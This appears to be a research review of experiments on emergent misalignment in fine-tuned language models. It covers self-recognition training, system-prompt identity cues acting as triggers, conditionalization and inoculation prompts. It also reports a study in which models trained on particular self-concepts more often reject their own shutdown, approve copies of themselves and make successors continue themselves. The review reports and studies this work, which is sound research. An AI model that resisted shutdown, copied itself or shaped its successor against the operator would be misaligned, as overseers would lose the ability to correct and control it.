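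Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with claims about both curing and preventing misalignment. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, which then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The treatments in the self-recognition experiments differ in length as well as subject, because the model's self-recognition response is a single digit, while correct advice can run to a paragraph.

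A control in the earlier write-up addresses much of this. It used the same articles and summaries but trained the model to pick the longer summary instead of its own. This training barely changed misalignment in Qwen or Seed, whether it came before or after the harmful training. The result supports the view that authorship matters in the task, although that version of the experiment measured misalignment only with TruthfulQA. The control did not work for GPT-4.1, because its own summaries were consistently longer than Claude's.

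### Random labels

If a weakened sense of authorship contributes to misalignment, weakening it on purpose should make misalignment worse. To test this, Tagade and colleagues kept the same articles and summaries but assigned the label "1" or "2" at random. On Qwen and Seed, training on these random labels increased the misalignment from all three harmful datasets, whether it came before or after the harmful training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every GPT-4.1 model trained on both the random labels and harmful data, so those models have no scores. The researchers take the rejections as a sign of severe misalignment.

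This is the best evidence that a model's sense of authorship can affect its behavior, but it lacks a control for the random labels, which also teach a model that its answers need not depend on the question. Training a model on random labels for an unrelated task, such as judging which of two summaries is longer, would show whether confusion about authorship does more damage than random labels alone.

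### Misalignment passed on through self-reports

Most experiments in earlier sections train a behavior and then look for a change in self-description. Tagade and colleagues also tried the reverse. They took GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular aesthetics, collected its answers to questions from a dataset about AI consciousness, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on those answers. The new copy was slightly more misaligned on average than the model trained on the aesthetics data. The increase came from the monitoring and colleague scenarios, and the new copy was less misaligned on ordinary questions. Training on the original GPT-4.1's answers had no similar effect.

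A model can therefore pick up misbehavior from another model's statements about itself. This experiment also comes closest to comparing a model's own text with text from another source, but the two sets of answers differ in content as well as source. The original model's answers were also close to what the new copy would have said, so it had little to learn from them. The researchers mention subliminal learning as a possible explanation. Having an unrelated model paraphrase the misaligned answers would help test this. If the paraphrases passed on as much misalignment, the content would be responsible, with little contribution from hidden signals.

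Self-reports can also reduce misalignment. When Tagade and colleagues mixed self-reports into the aesthetics data, GPT-4.1 became less misaligned than when they mixed in ordinary instructions or used an inoculation prompt. Self-reports helped less with insecure code, which had left GPT-4.1's self-descriptions mostly intact. They therefore argue that such treatments work best where the harmful data would otherwise fragment the model's identity. This argument is based on two datasets and one model, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

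### "You are Qwen" in the system prompt

Qwen 2.5 has a default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The software that formats training examples adds it to any example without a system prompt. The usual harmful datasets have no system prompts, so many Qwen models learned to misbehave with a prompt that states their identity, perhaps without the experimenters noticing.

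When Tagade and colleagues removed only the sentence from the training examples, misalignment in Qwen 2.5 32B fell for all three harmful datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice. They conclude that emergent misalignment exploits a coherent identity. On this reading, a model trained with the sentence learns that Qwen gives bad advice, while a model trained without it learns something less specific to Qwen.

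A 2026 project that tried to replicate the conditional misalignment described by Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect by accident. The project trained a control copy of Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 supposedly benign conversations whose final answers came from GPT-4.1, but every example included Qwen's default prompt by mistake. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to 26 questions, with and without Qwen's name in the prompt at test time.

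| Model | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | "You are a helpful assistant." |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, first run | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuned, second run | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned, third run | 5.4% | 1.7% |

Text that Qwen had not written, and that was not meant to be harmful, made the model misbehave, and more so under its own name. The effect is small, though. In the first run, the name also made more answers too incoherent to count, and including them in the total narrows the gap from 2.9 to 1.7 points. Almost all of the gap came from 18 practical questions that the author added, such as whether to keep driving on grinding brakes, and it was close to zero on the eight standard questions. The data may not have been entirely benign either, because the earlier turns of many conversations came from an older collection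 in which an audit judged about 6% of the preferred answers not harmless. No copy was trained on Qwen's own answers for comparison, so the misbehavior may have had nothing to do with who wrote the text.

### Any constant prompt as a trigger

A rival explanation does not involve identity. A sentence that appears in every training example can become a cue for whatever the examples teach, even if its content is unrelated. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) uses the term "conditionalization" for a learned trait that a model shows mainly when some feature of the training context is present. On this explanation, removing "You are Qwen" during training but keeping it in the test would weaken misalignment just because the two contexts differ.

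Riché and Warncke tested this in seven training setups by adding various fixed prompts, including irrelevant ones such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." Training with an irrelevant prompt often suppressed some of the trained traits when the prompt was absent at test time. For bad medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), misalignment was close to its highest when training and testing used the same prompt. For insecure code, models trained under Qwen's default prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant" were less misaligned than models trained and tested under the second prompt. So misalignment can be strong when neither the training prompt nor the test prompt names Qwen, which the identity explanation does not predict.

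The evidence is mixed. In one setup, which taught models to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalize better. Results on another setup were inconclusive, and each data point came from a single training run. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) also limits how much a change of prompt can explain, because the effect evidently depends on the kind of training. When the system prompt changed between training and testing, an ordinary fine-tuned model's score for the trained trait fell by only 6.7 points, while the score of one model trained with a protective method fell from 33.3 to 4.8.

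Removing the identity prompt from testing as well as training would help decide between the two explanations for Tagade and colleagues' result. If a mismatch between training and testing fully explained the result, a model trained without the prompt should be fully misaligned when tested without it. According to the discussion of their earlier write-up, misalignment rose only slightly in that test. This favors the identity explanation, or at least suggests that something about that particular sentence matters. A natural next step is to repeat the experiment with "You are Llama, created by Meta" and with a sentence of the same length about Venus.

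In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on harmful advice with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then tried many other system prompts to see which ones brought the misbehavior back. For each prompt, they compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the training examples. The closer the match, the more the model misbehaved, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the 7B model and 0.77 for the 14B model. Similarity in wording and meaning, measured with a separate embedding model, correlated less strongly with misbehavior, at 0.67 and 0.51.

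In this account, a prompt triggers misbehavior if it puts the model in a state like the one it was in during training. Any sentence that stayed the same across the training examples could do that, but one that strongly affects the model's state might do it more reliably and across more rewordings. A model's own name is a plausible candidate, especially if post-training used it constantly. The results are correlations, and Kwon and colleagues did not test identity prompts specifically.

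Experimenters cannot test identity by removing a sentence from the system prompt if the model has no such sentence. Seed-OSS-36B has no default system prompt and still becomes misaligned. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection deliberately trained Beam's identity into its weights. Half of the initial identity examples used Beam's default prompt and half used a generic one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for keeping its identity when users tried to change it. To test identity in a model like Beam, an experimenter would need to change the identity by training.

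### Changing what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models to hold one of five views of what "I" means. In one, the model is its weight file and ends when no copy of that file exists. In another, it is the process now running and ends when that process does, even if another process continues the conversation. The remaining three identify the model with its model family, its objective, or its stable preferences. They trained each view with 1,200 question-and-answer pairs, filtered to remove any statement of a wish, intention or value judgment, so the pairs described what would end the model without saying that it should mind.

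In a hypothetical scenario, a maintainer proposed to end one feature of the model's deployment, for example by deleting its weights, and asked the model for approval. On average, models became more likely to reject the proposal that would end the feature they had learned to call themselves. They did not become more protective in general, since rejections became less likely in 14 of the 20 comparisons for other features. The first column of figures in the table shows the increase. The other columns come from scenarios with a second deployment, either identical to the model's own or unrelated to it.

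| "I" refers to | Increase in rejecting its own end | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (original models) | – | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | 52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | 27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% |
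| Objective | 8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Stable preferences | 24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% |

Besides self-defense, the self-descriptions affected how models handled copying themselves and configuring a successor. The original models approved making a pointless copy of themselves 15% of the time. Models that identified with a running process approved it 24% of the time, and those that identified with something copyable did so 42 to 53% of the time. When they could configure a successor, models that identified with their family, objective or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48% of answers. The original models did so in 4% and otherwise left the successor to follow the operator.

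These are choices in imagined scenarios, and each model had a single training run. Some baselines are also unreliable. For example, the original gpt-oss-120b, one of the five models, declined to give a decision in 55 of 64 responses about replacing its weights. Still, a general rise in self-protection doesn't easily explain the pattern, because the same kind of training produced opposite reactions to the same event. When an identical copy would survive, a model that took itself to be its weights usually accepted a shutdown, while one that took itself to be the running process usually refused.

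Hao and Ho did not train any harmful behavior, but their result suggests that whether a model attributes such behavior to itself could depend on what it identifies with. A model that identifies with its running process could truthfully deny writing any of its training examples, even if an earlier copy with the same weights had generated all of them. If it identifies with its preferences, it might claim another author's bad advice as its own because it now has the same tendencies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers used to teach these models what "I" refers to, and each model wrote the reasoning that preceded those answers. Text written by another model can evidently change a model's idea of itself, although the experiment does not show how much the model's own reasoning contributed.

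An experiment comparing self-generated misbehavior with misbehavior from other sources could therefore give different results depending on what "I" means to the model. Researchers could find this out before any harmful training by asking the original model whether an identical deployment would be "me" and whether it would count that deployment's answers as its own.
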